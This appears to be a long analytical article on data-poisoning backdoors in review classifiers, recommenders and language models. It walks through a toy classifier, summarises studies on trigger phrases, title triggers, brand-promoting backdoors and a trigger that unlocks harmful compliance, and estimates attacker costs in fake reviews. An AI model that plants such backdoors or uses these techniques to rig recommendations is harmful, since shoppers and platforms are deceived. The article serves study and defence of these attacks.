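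Suppose the attacker adds an unusual word to a review that complains about a product but gives it five stars. Nothing else in the text explains the rating, so training changes the word's weight much more than it would in a review full of praise, where the praise already explains the five stars.

### Six reviews, step by step

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, use a very simple classifier to work out which poisoned examples should be most effective. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and converts the total s into a probability with the logistic function:

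P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A total of 0 gives 50%, so the verdict is positive for any total above 0. During training, each review changes the weight of every word in it:

change in weight = learning rate × (label − P) × number of times the word appears

The label is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The change is larger the further the prediction was from the label.

Take a rare word with a weight of 0 and a negative review whose other words add up to −2. The classifier gives this review a 12% chance of being positive. An attacker now posts six reviews with the same wording plus the rare word, and gives each five stars. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first review adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.12) = 0.44 to the word's weight:

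| Poisoned review | Total before training | P(positive) | Increase in the word's weight | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | 12% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −1.56 | 17% | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −1.15 | 24% | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| 4 | −0.77 | 32% | 0.34 | 1.57 |
| 5 | −0.43 | 40% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| 6 | −0.12 | 47% | 0.27 | 2.14 |

A negative review with this wording now totals −2 + 2.14 = 0.14 if it contains the word. Its probability of being positive is 54%, so it is now classified as positive. Without the word, the same review still totals −2 and gets 12%, because the word's weight isn't added.

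The backdoor is still weak. In a harsher review, whose other words add up to −4, the keyword raises the probability only from 2% to 13%. The backdoor is also fragile, because if one genuine customer uses the word in an equally negative review with a negative rating, the weight drops to 1.87 and the model returns to its original verdict. A rare word therefore works better than one like "kettle", which appears in thousands of honest reviews.

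True labels would be much less efficient. If the six reviews were favourable, with other words adding up to +2, they would raise the keyword's weight to only 0.32. The attacker would need almost a hundred such reviews to get the weight above 2.

For simplicity, the example keeps the weights of all other words fixed and uses each review for a single update. Real training usually goes through the data several times, which gives the poisoned reviews more influence. When Wan and colleagues poisoned a language model, the trigger worked in 21.4% of test cases after two passes through the data and in 92.8% after ten.

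Six is also not a general minimum. According to the formula, a single review that used the word five times would raise the word's weight to 2.20. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough for linear models and some neural networks, if the attacker can make it strong enough. Their attacker can also strengthen the trigger in the input to the finished model, which may not be possible with ordinary text. They did not study whether a defender would notice the poisoned example.

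### How genuine reviews help the attacker

If the other weights can change too, each fake review raises the weights of "leaks" and "slow" as well as that of the keyword. A classifier trained only on the fakes might learn to treat "leaks" as positive. But many genuine reviews contain "leaks" alongside one star, which lowers its weight again. The keyword's weight isn't lowered, because genuine reviews don't contain the keyword.

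Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a backdoor considerably. In one experiment, they used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a white patch to the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these, the network classified only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of normal images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead reduced it to 6.2%, so the extra images strengthened the backdoor only if they resembled the poisoned ones.

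The model nearly always classified patched images of 0 to 4 as 7s, with or without the extra clean images. But the clean images affected how well the trigger worked on digits that the researchers had never poisoned. Similarly, if all the fake reviews in a shop were about kettles, genuine kettle reviews might help the keyword work on toasters.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

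L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the two are apart from the trigger. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The paper illustrates the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. But with only 50 poisoned examples, L stays at about 0.03 however much clean data there is.

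So clean data can't make up for too few poisoned examples. In one experiment, a language model learned to answer in German when the user's name was Michael, but it needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. This was harder to learn than a false star rating because none of the poisoned examples contained any German. The number needed varies with the task. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data.

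### "James Bond" as a sign of a good review

Researchers tried triggers on review classifiers before large language models became common. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) describes planting a whole sentence in the training data of a film review classifier, so that the classifier would label negative reviews containing it as positive. The attacker has to insert the sentence in every review they want misclassified.

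In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead used phrases that ordinary people might write. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The training set had 67,439 examples, although most were fragments of about 7,000 full sentences. They added up to 50 negative sentences about the film *James Bond: No Time to Die* and labelled them as positive.

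For the test, they took 100 other negative sentences and replaced the subject of each with the film's title. With 50 poisoned examples, the model classified all 100 as positive. The attack worked equally well with two other phrases, one of which was "this talentless actor". Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points from 94.8%.

Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the attack could work without the trigger phrase appearing in the poisoned examples. They built a program that replaced the words of each example one at a time, using an estimate of how each change would affect the trained model, until none of the phrase was left. Fifty of these examples made the model misclassify 49% of the negative sentences about James Bond. A shop might therefore not remove the backdoor by deleting every review that contains a suspicious keyword. But the altered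 sentences were often not fluent English, and the researchers tested them only on the type of model they had designed them for.

They also found that controlling what a model writes was harder than controlling how it classifies a text. In a separate experiment, they trained a language model on about 50,000 online comments and tried to make it write negative sentences about the Apple iPhone. Even when the poisoned examples named the phone, at least 50 were needed to have an effect. With 150 examples that did not name it, nearly 20% of the model's sentences about the phone were negative. The difference matters for shopping assistants, which write an answer instead of choosing between two labels.

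### Triggers that spread to other tasks

Wan and colleagues studied whether a trigger planted in some tasks would also work in others when a model is trained to follow instructions for many tasks. They trained versions of the T5 language model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half for judging sentiment and half for detecting abusive comments. They poisoned five of the ten datasets and tested the models on thirteen new tasks, including classifying product and food reviews.

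A model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of negative texts mentioning James Bond as positive when its training data included 100 poisoned examples with false labels. When the poisoned examples had true labels, it misclassified 55.6% of these texts with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Its accuracy on texts without the trigger did not fall. False labels are also much more effective in the word-weight classifier.

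The simple classifier also led to a method for choosing poisoned examples, which is to pick those that mention the trigger many times and otherwise sound very negative. Choosing examples this way helped the trigger spread to tasks about abusive comments, where the success rate was 70.7%, compared with 37.7% for randomly chosen examples. But on sentiment tasks the random examples did better, with a success rate of 83.8% compared with 69.2% for the selected ones. An attacker who cares only about product reviews may therefore not need a special selection method.

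Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests. The model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as many texts as the one with 770 million. An 11-billion-parameter model was no more vulnerable than the 3-billion one, but the error rate was already near its maximum. Wan and colleagues also reversed the attack so that models treated "James Bond" as a sign of a negative text, and it succeeded 81% of the time.

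The 100 poisoned examples were about 2% of the training data. In a shop with two million reviews, 2% would be 40,000 fake reviews. These experiments don't show whether an attacker would need to poison the same share of the data or only about 100 examples.

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the false-label attack on newer models from three companies, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters. With 150 poisoned examples, or 3% of the data, the "James Bond" trigger succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases. When the researchers inserted a name that was not in the poisoned data, the models made the same mistake in about 20% of cases, so most of the effect came from the trigger.

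They also tested incomplete versions of the phrase. These are the results for Llama 3.2-3B after training with one trigger:

| Text in the test example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% |
| One other word between "James" and "Bond" | 74% |
| Two other words between them | 50% |
| Twenty other words between them | 44% |
| "James" only | 43% |
| "Bond" only | 41% |

A trigger therefore doesn't need an exact match. Customers who happen to write something similar could partly activate it, which might make the backdoor easier to notice. When the researchers trained a model on several similar triggers together, the phrase worked nearly as well with twenty words in the middle as with none.

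This later study confirms the basic result, but its design closely follows that of Wan and colleagues. Its models also classified texts and did not rank products for customers.

### From one review to a product's page

A sentiment classifier judges one text at a time, while DeepCoNN and similar recommenders combine all of a product's reviews before predicting a customer's rating. This could make a false label much less effective. Suppose a kettle has 200 genuine ratings and an attacker adds one five-star review containing the keyword. The keyword is then in the kettle's text in all 201 of its training examples, but only one of them has the attacker's rating. If the genuine ratings are mostly low, the model may even learn to associate the keyword with low ratings.

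The attacker's ratings would count for much more on products with few genuine ratings. But the keyword would then have to appear on enough of these products for the model to link high ratings to the word rather than to some other feature the products share.

A shop that never trains its model on reviews cannot have this kind of backdoor, even if an assistant reads the reviews when it answers questions.

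### Where the keyword has to reappear

After training, there are four places where a recommender might encounter the keyword again, depending on which text the shop gives it:

| Place | Who can put the keyword there | Whose recommendations change |
|---|---|---|
| A product's reviews | Anyone who can post a review | Those of every customer to whom the system might show the product |
| A product's title or description | The seller | Those of every customer to whom the system might show the product |
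| A customer's own past reviews | That customer | That customer's |
| A shopper's question to an assistant | That shopper | The answer to that question |

If the trigger is a keyword in a product's reviews, an outside reviewer could carry out the whole attack alone. The attacker would post the poisoned reviews, wait for the shop to retrain its model, then post the keyword under the product they want to promote. However, a single well-chosen review can raise a rating predicted by DeepCoNN even without a backdoor. A backdoor would also let the attacker reuse the same word on many products, including ones that didn't exist when the model was trained, and choose when to do so. An attacker who had linked the keyword to low ratings could also post it under a competitor's product.

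A title or description is a more dependable place for a trigger than a review because the seller controls it and the recommender may use it even if it doesn't use reviews. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) tests triggers attached to items, using fake users who interact with those items. A trigger planted through reviews might also work in a title if an LLM-based recommender receives everything as text in one prompt, especially since Wan and colleagues found that a trigger can spread between tasks. This is less likely if the recommender uses separate networks for reviews and titles.

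The seller's own brand name could also be the trigger, since it is already in all of its product titles. The backdoor would then be hard to tell apart from a good reputation, because a recommender should learn that customers like a certain brand. The only problem would be that the ratings were false.

The trigger would have to be something that genuine customers write, because a keyword that appears only in fake accounts' reviews would change only what those accounts see. A seller of camping stoves, for example, might want to show its stove to customers who have mentioned "wild camping" in any review. Fake accounts could use the phrase in several reviews and give the stove five stars. The recommender would then learn that people who write about wild camping like this stove. This is close to an ordinary promotion attack, with the phrase used in place of filler products.

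A trigger in a shopper's question could be the most valuable to an attacker, because the shopper is already looking for something to buy. If the trigger were "kettle for hard water", everyone who asked for one might be shown the attacker's product. The attacker can't type the shopper's question, but could advertise a slogan or an invented feature name and hope that shoppers repeat it. The attacker could also use links that pass text to an assistant, which companies have already used to deliver hidden instructions.

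For both review histories and questions, the attacker needs a phrase that other people will use. But a phrase that many people use will probably also appear in many honest reviews, and their ratings will weaken the false association. In the word-weight example, one honest review cancelled the effect of six fake ones. An invented feature name avoids this problem only until genuine customers start using it in their own reviews.

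## Has a trigger word been shown to work in a recommender?

Yes, trigger words have worked in two kinds of experiment. Researchers have made a recommender favour any product with a certain word in its title, and they have made language models name a chosen brand whenever a question contains a certain phrase. In both cases the attacker had access that an ordinary reviewer lacks. No published experiment appears to have planted a trigger in a recommender through customer reviews.

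### A word in the product title

Ning, Fan and Li ran the most direct test in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*. Their attack, BadRec, has four steps:

1. The attacker adds the trigger to the titles of some products.
2. Fake users interact with those products, so the data records them as choices.
3. The platform trains its recommender in the usual way on the genuine and fake data together.
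4. Later, somebody adds the trigger to the title of the product they want to promote.

In the third step, the model learns that users choose products with this word in the title. Because the association is with the word, it can also apply to a product that no fake user has interacted with.

The main target was LLaRA, which gives a language model the titles of a user's past items, together with numbers from a conventional recommender, and has it pick the next item from a short list of candidates. With 1% of LLaRA's training data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 96% and 100% on three datasets. Normal accuracy hardly changed, as measured by H@1, the share of cases in which the model's first choice is the item the user really chose next.

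The second victim, TALLRec, answers yes or no to whether a user will like a particular item. The researchers trained it on 16 examples, one of them poisoned, for a poisoning rate of 6.25%. The paper's headline figure of 1% therefore applies only to LLaRA. To have any effect, a poisoned example has to be among the few that the platform uses. If a platform drew 16 examples at random from data that was 1% poisoned, it would have about a 15% chance of drawing at least one poisoned example.

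These results are strong, but LLaRA chooses from a short list that already includes the product. A large shop first has to cut millions of products down to such a list, often with a different system that the attacker hasn't poisoned. The trigger can't help a product that drops out at that stage, as some of the altered listings did in the tests by Yin and colleagues.

### An insider who sells the word

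Ning, Fan and Li imagine an insider at the platform who plants the backdoor and then sells the trigger to merchants. A merchant who buys it adds the word to a product title and needs no fake accounts or technical knowledge.

The scenario makes sense commercially because the insider pays for the poisoning once and can sell the result many times. But each sale also makes the word less valuable. If five of the ten kettles on a list have the trigger in their titles, the model still has to choose among the five. And an odd word that spreads through the titles of unrelated products is easier to notice than one that appears in a single listing. (The same paper proposes a detector for such titles, P-Scanner.)

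The attack may not require an insider. A seller can edit the titles of their own products and open fake accounts to choose those products. A seller with enough products might therefore be able to carry out the attack alone, although the experiment didn't test whether one seller's titles would be varied enough for the trigger word to work in other titles.

An outside reviewer can't do it, because reviewers can't edit titles.

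### Phrases that need no backdoor

Some phrases promote a product even in a model that nobody has poisoned. *A Resource for Studying Textual Poisoning Attacks against Embedding-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025) tests a "trigger attack" on a film recommender. The system turns each film's description into a list of numbers and averages the lists for the films a user has watched, giving recent ones more weight. It then retrieves the films whose lists are closest to that average and passes them to a language model for the final ranking.

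The attacker copies a phrase word for word into the description of an obscure film, such as a claim that it won several Oscars. This moves the film's numbers towards those of popular films, because the software that produces them already associates Oscars with popular films. Nazary and colleagues report that changing as little as 10% of a description's text, by this or one of three other methods, could noticeably raise or lower a film's position while the system's overall accuracy stayed about the same.

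This is serving-time manipulation even though the paper calls it poisoning. The recommender didn't learn a secret meaning for the phrase, and anybody could discover its effect by trying it.

A word in a title could help a product because it triggers a backdoor or because it is good advertising. To separate the two, researchers have to test the same word on a clean model. Only the additional effect on the poisoned model is evidence of a backdoor.

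### "Fast food" and McDonald's

In the other positive result, the trigger was a phrase in a question. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, trained language models to recommend McDonald's whenever somebody asked a general question containing "fast food". They mixed 1,000 ordinary instruction-answer pairs with 10 to 200 poisoned ones, each of which paired a question containing the trigger with an answer recommending the brand.

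A language model did most of the attacker's work. It proposed the trigger, wrote the poisoned pairs, and checked that each one read naturally, with up to three rounds of revision. For 100 poisoned pairs, the whole process, including the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents in computing time. The table shows the attack success rate by the number of poisoned pairs:

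| Model | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 66% | 89% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 63% | 82% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | – | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | Almost 100% |

The 200 poisoned pairs make up 16.7% of all 1,200 training examples, far more than the 1% in the LLaRA test. The paper's figure of 20% is relative to the 1,000 clean examples.

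The success rates with ten poisoned pairs are hard to interpret because McDonald's is an obvious answer to a question about fast food. A clean model would sometimes give that answer too, and the results table doesn't include a clean model for comparison. Li, Li and colleagues also tested four older attacks that use other kinds of trigger. With ten poisoned pairs, all five attacks had similar success rates on the same model, ranging from 30% to 37% on Qwen and from 52% to 61% on Llama. We would expect this if the models would have given some of those answers without poisoning. The rise to over 90% with more poisoned pairs must be mostly due to the poisoning, but a little-known burger chain would have made a better test.

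The trigger is valuable because customers type "fast food" on their own, so the attacker doesn't have to get the phrase in front of the model after training. However, the attacker has to write both the questions and the answers in the training data. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers uploaded the poisoned data themselves through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In a shop, an employee or a supplier of training data would be in that position. A review becomes a question and answer only if the shop converts it, and the shop then decides what both look like.

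The models in the experiment also had no product catalogue, customer history or list of candidates to rank. The test shows that a phrase can make a language model name a brand, which is part of what a shopping assistant does.

### A popular product as the trigger

In the newest test, the trigger is a product in the customer's history rather than a word, and the attacker needs only fake accounts.

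Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, attacked a type of recommender that represents every product by a short code. A small language model receives the codes of a customer's past items in order and generates the code of the next one. It receives no titles or reviews. The researchers added fake histories, each made up of some random products, then a popular product, then the target. For comparison, they also tried fake histories without the popular product. Fakes made up 1% of all histories in both cases.

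They measured success on test histories that ended with the popular product. The table shows how much more often the target appeared in the top ten with the poisoned model than with a clean one, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Fake histories without the trigger | Fake histories with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial and scientific products | 0.1 | 43.3 |
| Amazon office products | 0.0 | 33.5 |
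| MicroLens (short videos) | 1.3 | 9.8 |

This measure is stricter than a simple success rate because subtracting the clean model's result excludes recommendations the target would have received anyway. But every test history ended with the trigger, so the comparison doesn't show how often the target was recommended to other customers.

The full method, AlignPoison, replaces the random products with ones chosen by querying the recommender. It sends short histories to the recommender and keeps those for which the recommendations already include the popular product, favoring products that the system recommends often. AlignPoison outperformed the other attacks in the study by up to 16.3 percentage points.

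The attacker in this experiment has no access to the model, its training or the product text. Genuine customers activate the trigger by buying something popular, which solves the problem of getting it to reappear, but the fake purchases can be expensive. If a shop recorded only purchases and had 100,000 histories, the attacker would need to add about 1,000 fake ones. If the popular product sold for $20, buying it once for each fake history would alone cost $20,000.

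The result is also close to what a recommender is supposed to do, since the model should learn the same association if many customers really bought the target straight after the popular product. The attack resembles the earlier example in which thirty accounts placed a product beside a bestseller, except that this recommender generates its answer from the order of purchases. The result is good evidence that an outsider can plant conditional behaviour in a recommender, but it involves no text that a reviewer could write.

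### A fake customer as the trigger

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that seems to need just one fake customer account. The recommender, LightGCN, calculates each product's list of numbers from the lists of the customers connected to it. The trigger is the fake customer, which is connected to 20 target products. When the attacker inserts it, all 20 are supposed to move up the recommendation lists of a chosen group of customers.

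In the experiments, target products appeared in the top ten recommendations for at least 99% of the chosen users on all four datasets. On average, they filled between 71% and 92% of the ten places.

One account can't normally do this. In LightGCN's formula, a customer with 20 connections affects a product no more if the customer is fake than if the customer is genuine. The fake customer's power comes from its own list of numbers, which a separate neural network generates to suit the target products, and from a recommender that has learned to respond to it. The researchers trained both networks at the same time by minimising

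L = α × L_trigger + β × L_limit + γ × L_rec

The last term, L_rec, is the recommender's ordinary training error. L_trigger falls when the chosen users' scores for the target products rise above those for competing products. L_limit stops training from pushing the candidate products away from these users before the attack. Without it, the products the attacker wanted to promote received fewer recommendations than normal while the backdoor was dormant.

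The paper states that a backdoor attack leaves the original training procedure unchanged, but its method adds two terms to the quantity that the recommender minimises during training. The attacker therefore has to control the training, which an employee or a supplier of a finished model could do. A seller who opens an account can't control the training or set the account's list of numbers.

Li, Jin and colleagues report that accuracy fell by no more than about 5%, which is true in percentage points. On the Amazon data, the share of the top 20 recommendations that matched users' real choices fell from 20.1% to 17.1% once the trigger was in place, a relative drop of 15%. It had already fallen to 18.5% while the backdoor was dormant. A platform that compared the model with an earlier version might notice a drop of that size, but it wouldn't know the cause.

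### The experiment nobody has published

The two parts of a review backdoor have been demonstrated separately. Wan and colleagues planted triggers in language models that classify reviews, and Ning, Fan and Li planted them in recommenders through titles. No test has trained a recommender on fake customer reviews containing a keyword and shown that the keyword later changes which products customers see.

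The closest experiment is RAGAN, which also uses fake written reviews, but to promote one product immediately rather than to plant a trigger. Yang and colleagues found that general example reviews led Gemini to write general praise, so they selected examples with a lot of detail about a product's features, such as its material or weight, and took no more than one from any customer. They argue that variety between the fake reviews makes the attack harder to detect. But that variety works against a keyword backdoor, which depends on showing the model the same word with the same outcome many times. So we can infer little from RAGAN's high hit ratios about whether a keyword would work.

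Agent4SR comes closer in one respect because it repeats the target's features in reviews of other products. But the researchers tested it only as a promotion attack, so they didn't show whether one of the repeated words would later promote a different product.

One likely reason for the gap is that LLM-based recommenders such as LLaRA and TALLRec take item titles as input. Testing a trigger in reviews would require training a recommender on much longer text, which is slower and more expensive.

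### What would have to hold for reviews

For the title results to apply to reviews, the shop would have to train its recommender on review text, and the training data would have to link the keyword to the outcome the attacker wants. In BadRec, that outcome is a fake user choosing a product. Most research datasets treat a review as a choice, so posting one supplies both the keyword and the outcome. If a shop's recommender learns from purchases, the attack also requires a purchase, so the refund deals on Facebook would be a more realistic route than accounts that only post text.

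The keyword would then have to remain in the reviews after any processing the shop does before training. Deleting the fake reviews may come too late, since deletion typically took weeks on Amazon, and a recommender retrained every week would already have been trained on many of them.

Shortening the review text may be a bigger obstacle than deletion. A product title has perhaps eight words, and the recommender uses all of them. If it also uses 500 words of reviews per product, that is about four reviews at an average of 117 words each. When a kettle has 200 reviews and the shop picks four at random, each review has a 2% chance of being included. Of 1,000 fake reviews spread over products like this, about 20 would reach the model. The attacker's chances are much better if the shop picks the newest reviews, and probably worse if it picks those that customers have voted most helpful. If the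 shop condenses all 200 reviews into a short summary, the summary would probably leave out an unusual word.

Even a keyword that gets through may have less effect in a long text. Li, Li and colleagues also trained a model to assess scientific papers and tried to make it recommend acceptance whenever a short phrase appeared in the abstract. The attack succeeded in at most 56% of cases, even with half of the training examples poisoned. The researchers suspect that the length of the papers weakened the trigger. Their fast-food test also used a different model and task, so the comparison is only suggestive. A product page with hundreds of reviews is also a long text, so it might weaken a trigger in the same way.

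Finally, the recommender would have to read the keyword again when it makes a recommendation. A seller could put the word in a title, which the shop won't shorten much, but nobody appears to have tested whether a trigger learned from reviews also works in titles. If the word were in a review, that review would again have to be one of the four the shop selects.

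## How many poisoned examples do these attacks need?

The "James Bond" experiments by Wan and colleagues did not establish whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. In a shop with two million reviews, an attacker would need 100 fakes if the number matters, but 40,000 if the share does. At $19.37 per review, the figure calculated for the cheaper Amazon product, 100 fakes would cost $1,937 and 40,000 would cost about $775,000.

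Earlier research on poisoning a language model's initial training assumed that an attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that, for one kind of backdoor, success depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

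### The same 250 documents at every size

The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Following a common rule for efficient training, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text.

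They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. Nobody tested the numbers in between, so the minimum for this backdoor is only known to be between 100 and 250.

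The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, who introduced this attack in 2024, had let the attacker control 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

More clean text may dilute the poison, but Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could cancel out when the model and its training data grow together. A shop, however, may collect ten times as many reviews and still use a recommender of the same size. The runs with half and double the text are more relevant to that case because they varied the clean data fourfold without changing the model, and they also gave similar results.

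A second experiment used Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The researchers resumed its training from a saved copy and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch of training data. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, and the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor. When they filled whole batches of 1,024 text sequences with poison, Pythia needed four batches, or about 4,100 poisoned sequences, to learn the backdoor. The result was the same whether Pythia had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training.

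A shop that shuffles its reviews before training would spread the fakes over many batches. If it trained on reviews in the order they were posted, the fakes from a six-day campaign might land in only a few batches and have less effect.

### Smaller numbers in fine-tuning

A shop would probably fine-tune an existing large language model, continuing its training on the shop's own data, rather than train one from scratch. The most relevant experiment is therefore one in which Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. They used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which was at least 5% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

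The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives β = 32 when n is 1,000 and β = 37 when n is 100,000. Both are lower than the numbers in the experiment, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well. What the formula does capture is how slowly the number grows. A hundred times as much data adds only about five poisoned examples.

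The learning rate, which determines how far each adjustment moves the model's parameters, had a much larger effect. On 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The shop chooses the learning rate and outsiders can't see it, so an attacker could easily misjudge the number needed by a factor of four.

In another test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and to refuse all others. Again, the amount of clean data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made little difference. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger. When the researchers used a similar-looking phrase instead, the model behaved normally 93% of the time. This trigger was much more precise than the "James Bond" trigger, which Sivapiromrat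 and colleagues could often activate with only part of the name. This may be because the model's training data also included 100 harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal.

### How a backdoor fades

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate of the German trigger declined slowly over at least 1,700 batches. How fast it declined depended on how the researchers had arranged the poisoned examples, even though the success rate had first reached nearly 100% with every arrangement. In Llama, they placed all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and 100,000 clean examples then reduced the success rate almost to zero.

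Examples that directly contradicted the backdoor weakened it much faster. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate below 30%. The same treatment brought the rate close to zero on Pythia. Souly and colleagues therefore don't claim that a backdoor planted in a model's initial training would survive everything a developer does afterwards.

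Whether a backdoor would fade in a shop's recommender depends on how the shop retrains its model. If the shop updates its existing model using only new reviews, the effect of old fake reviews should weaken, and the attacker may have to keep posting. If it retrains from scratch each month on all its stored reviews, the model learns the backdoor again every time.

### Why a rare keyword resists dilution

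The word-weight classifier used earlier to explain backdoors shows why clean data may make so little difference. A review changes only the weights of the words it contains, so genuine reviews without the keyword don't change its weight, even if there are two million of them. The six fakes that raised the weight to 2.14 in the example would do the same in a shop of any size.

A keyword that customers already use is different. Suppose that k fake five-star reviews and g genuine negative ones contain the keyword, and that all of them have the wording from the example, whose other words add up to −2. After enough passes through the data, the classifier settles at

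P(positive) = k / (k + g)

The verdict is positive only if the fakes outnumber the genuine reviews that contain the keyword. If "limescale" appears in 500 genuine complaints of this kind, the attacker needs more than 500 fakes, and in a shop with a hundred times as many such complaints, more than 50,000. Success therefore depends on the fakes' share of the reviews that contain the keyword, not their share of all the reviews in the shop.

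Training on the same data repeatedly helps the attacker. When the classifier went through the data once, one honest review reversed the effect of six fakes. After many passes, the same seven reviews would give P = 6/7, or 86%. If no honest review contains the word, its weight rises with every pass, so one fake seen six times has the same effect as six fakes seen once. A count of poisoned examples is therefore hard to interpret without the number of passes. Souly and colleagues made only one pass in their fine-tuning experiments, whereas Wan and colleagues needed about ten to get their best result from 100 poisoned examples.

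Regularisation works in the other direction. This is a penalty for large weights, which designers add so that a model doesn't rely too heavily on rare patterns. Suppose training minimises the average error over n reviews plus a penalty of (λ/2) × weight². The keyword's weight stops rising when the pull of the fakes equals that of the penalty:

(k/n) × (1 − P) = λ × weight

The weight must reach 2 to cancel the −2, and at that weight P is 50%. This gives k = 4λn, so the number of fakes needed grows in proportion to the number of reviews. With λ = 0.00001, the attacker needs four fakes among 100,000 reviews and 400 among ten million.

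The result depends on whether the penalty is added to the average error or the total error. If it is added to the total, n drops out of the equation and the number of poisoned examples needed stays fixed. The substitute recommender that Wang and colleagues trained for IndirectAD uses the total. An outsider would rarely know which version a shop has chosen. If regularisation made large training sets harder to poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the effect was too weak to show.

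### Why promotion has to beat the competition

The fake reviews in a promotion attack have to compete with the rest of the data because they aren't tied to a rare word. The promoted product must outrank products that genuine customers like, and the evidence for those products usually grows with the number of customers.

In the earlier example of a related-products list, 40 of rival Q's 100 buyers had also bought the popular product P, but none of target T's ten had. The number of people who bought P affects both scores equally and cancels out, so T overtakes Q once the number of fake accounts, k, satisfies

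k / √(k + 10) > 40 / √100

which is the same as k² > 16 × (k + 10). With 22 accounts the left side is 484 and the right side 512. With 23 they are 529 and 528, so 23 is the minimum. The table shows what happens when the shop grows:

| | Original shop | 100 times larger, but T is still new | 100 times larger, including T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of P | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Buyers of Q | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
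| Buyers of both P and Q | 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Genuine buyers of T | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Fake accounts needed | 23 | 1,610 | 2,297 |

At $20 each, buying P for every fake account would cost $460 in the original shop and $32,200 in the larger one with a new T. The number of fakes grows almost as fast as the competition. Extra customers who buy none of the three products still make no difference. The attacker could also choose a less popular P, which would have weaker rivals, but fewer people would then see the list.

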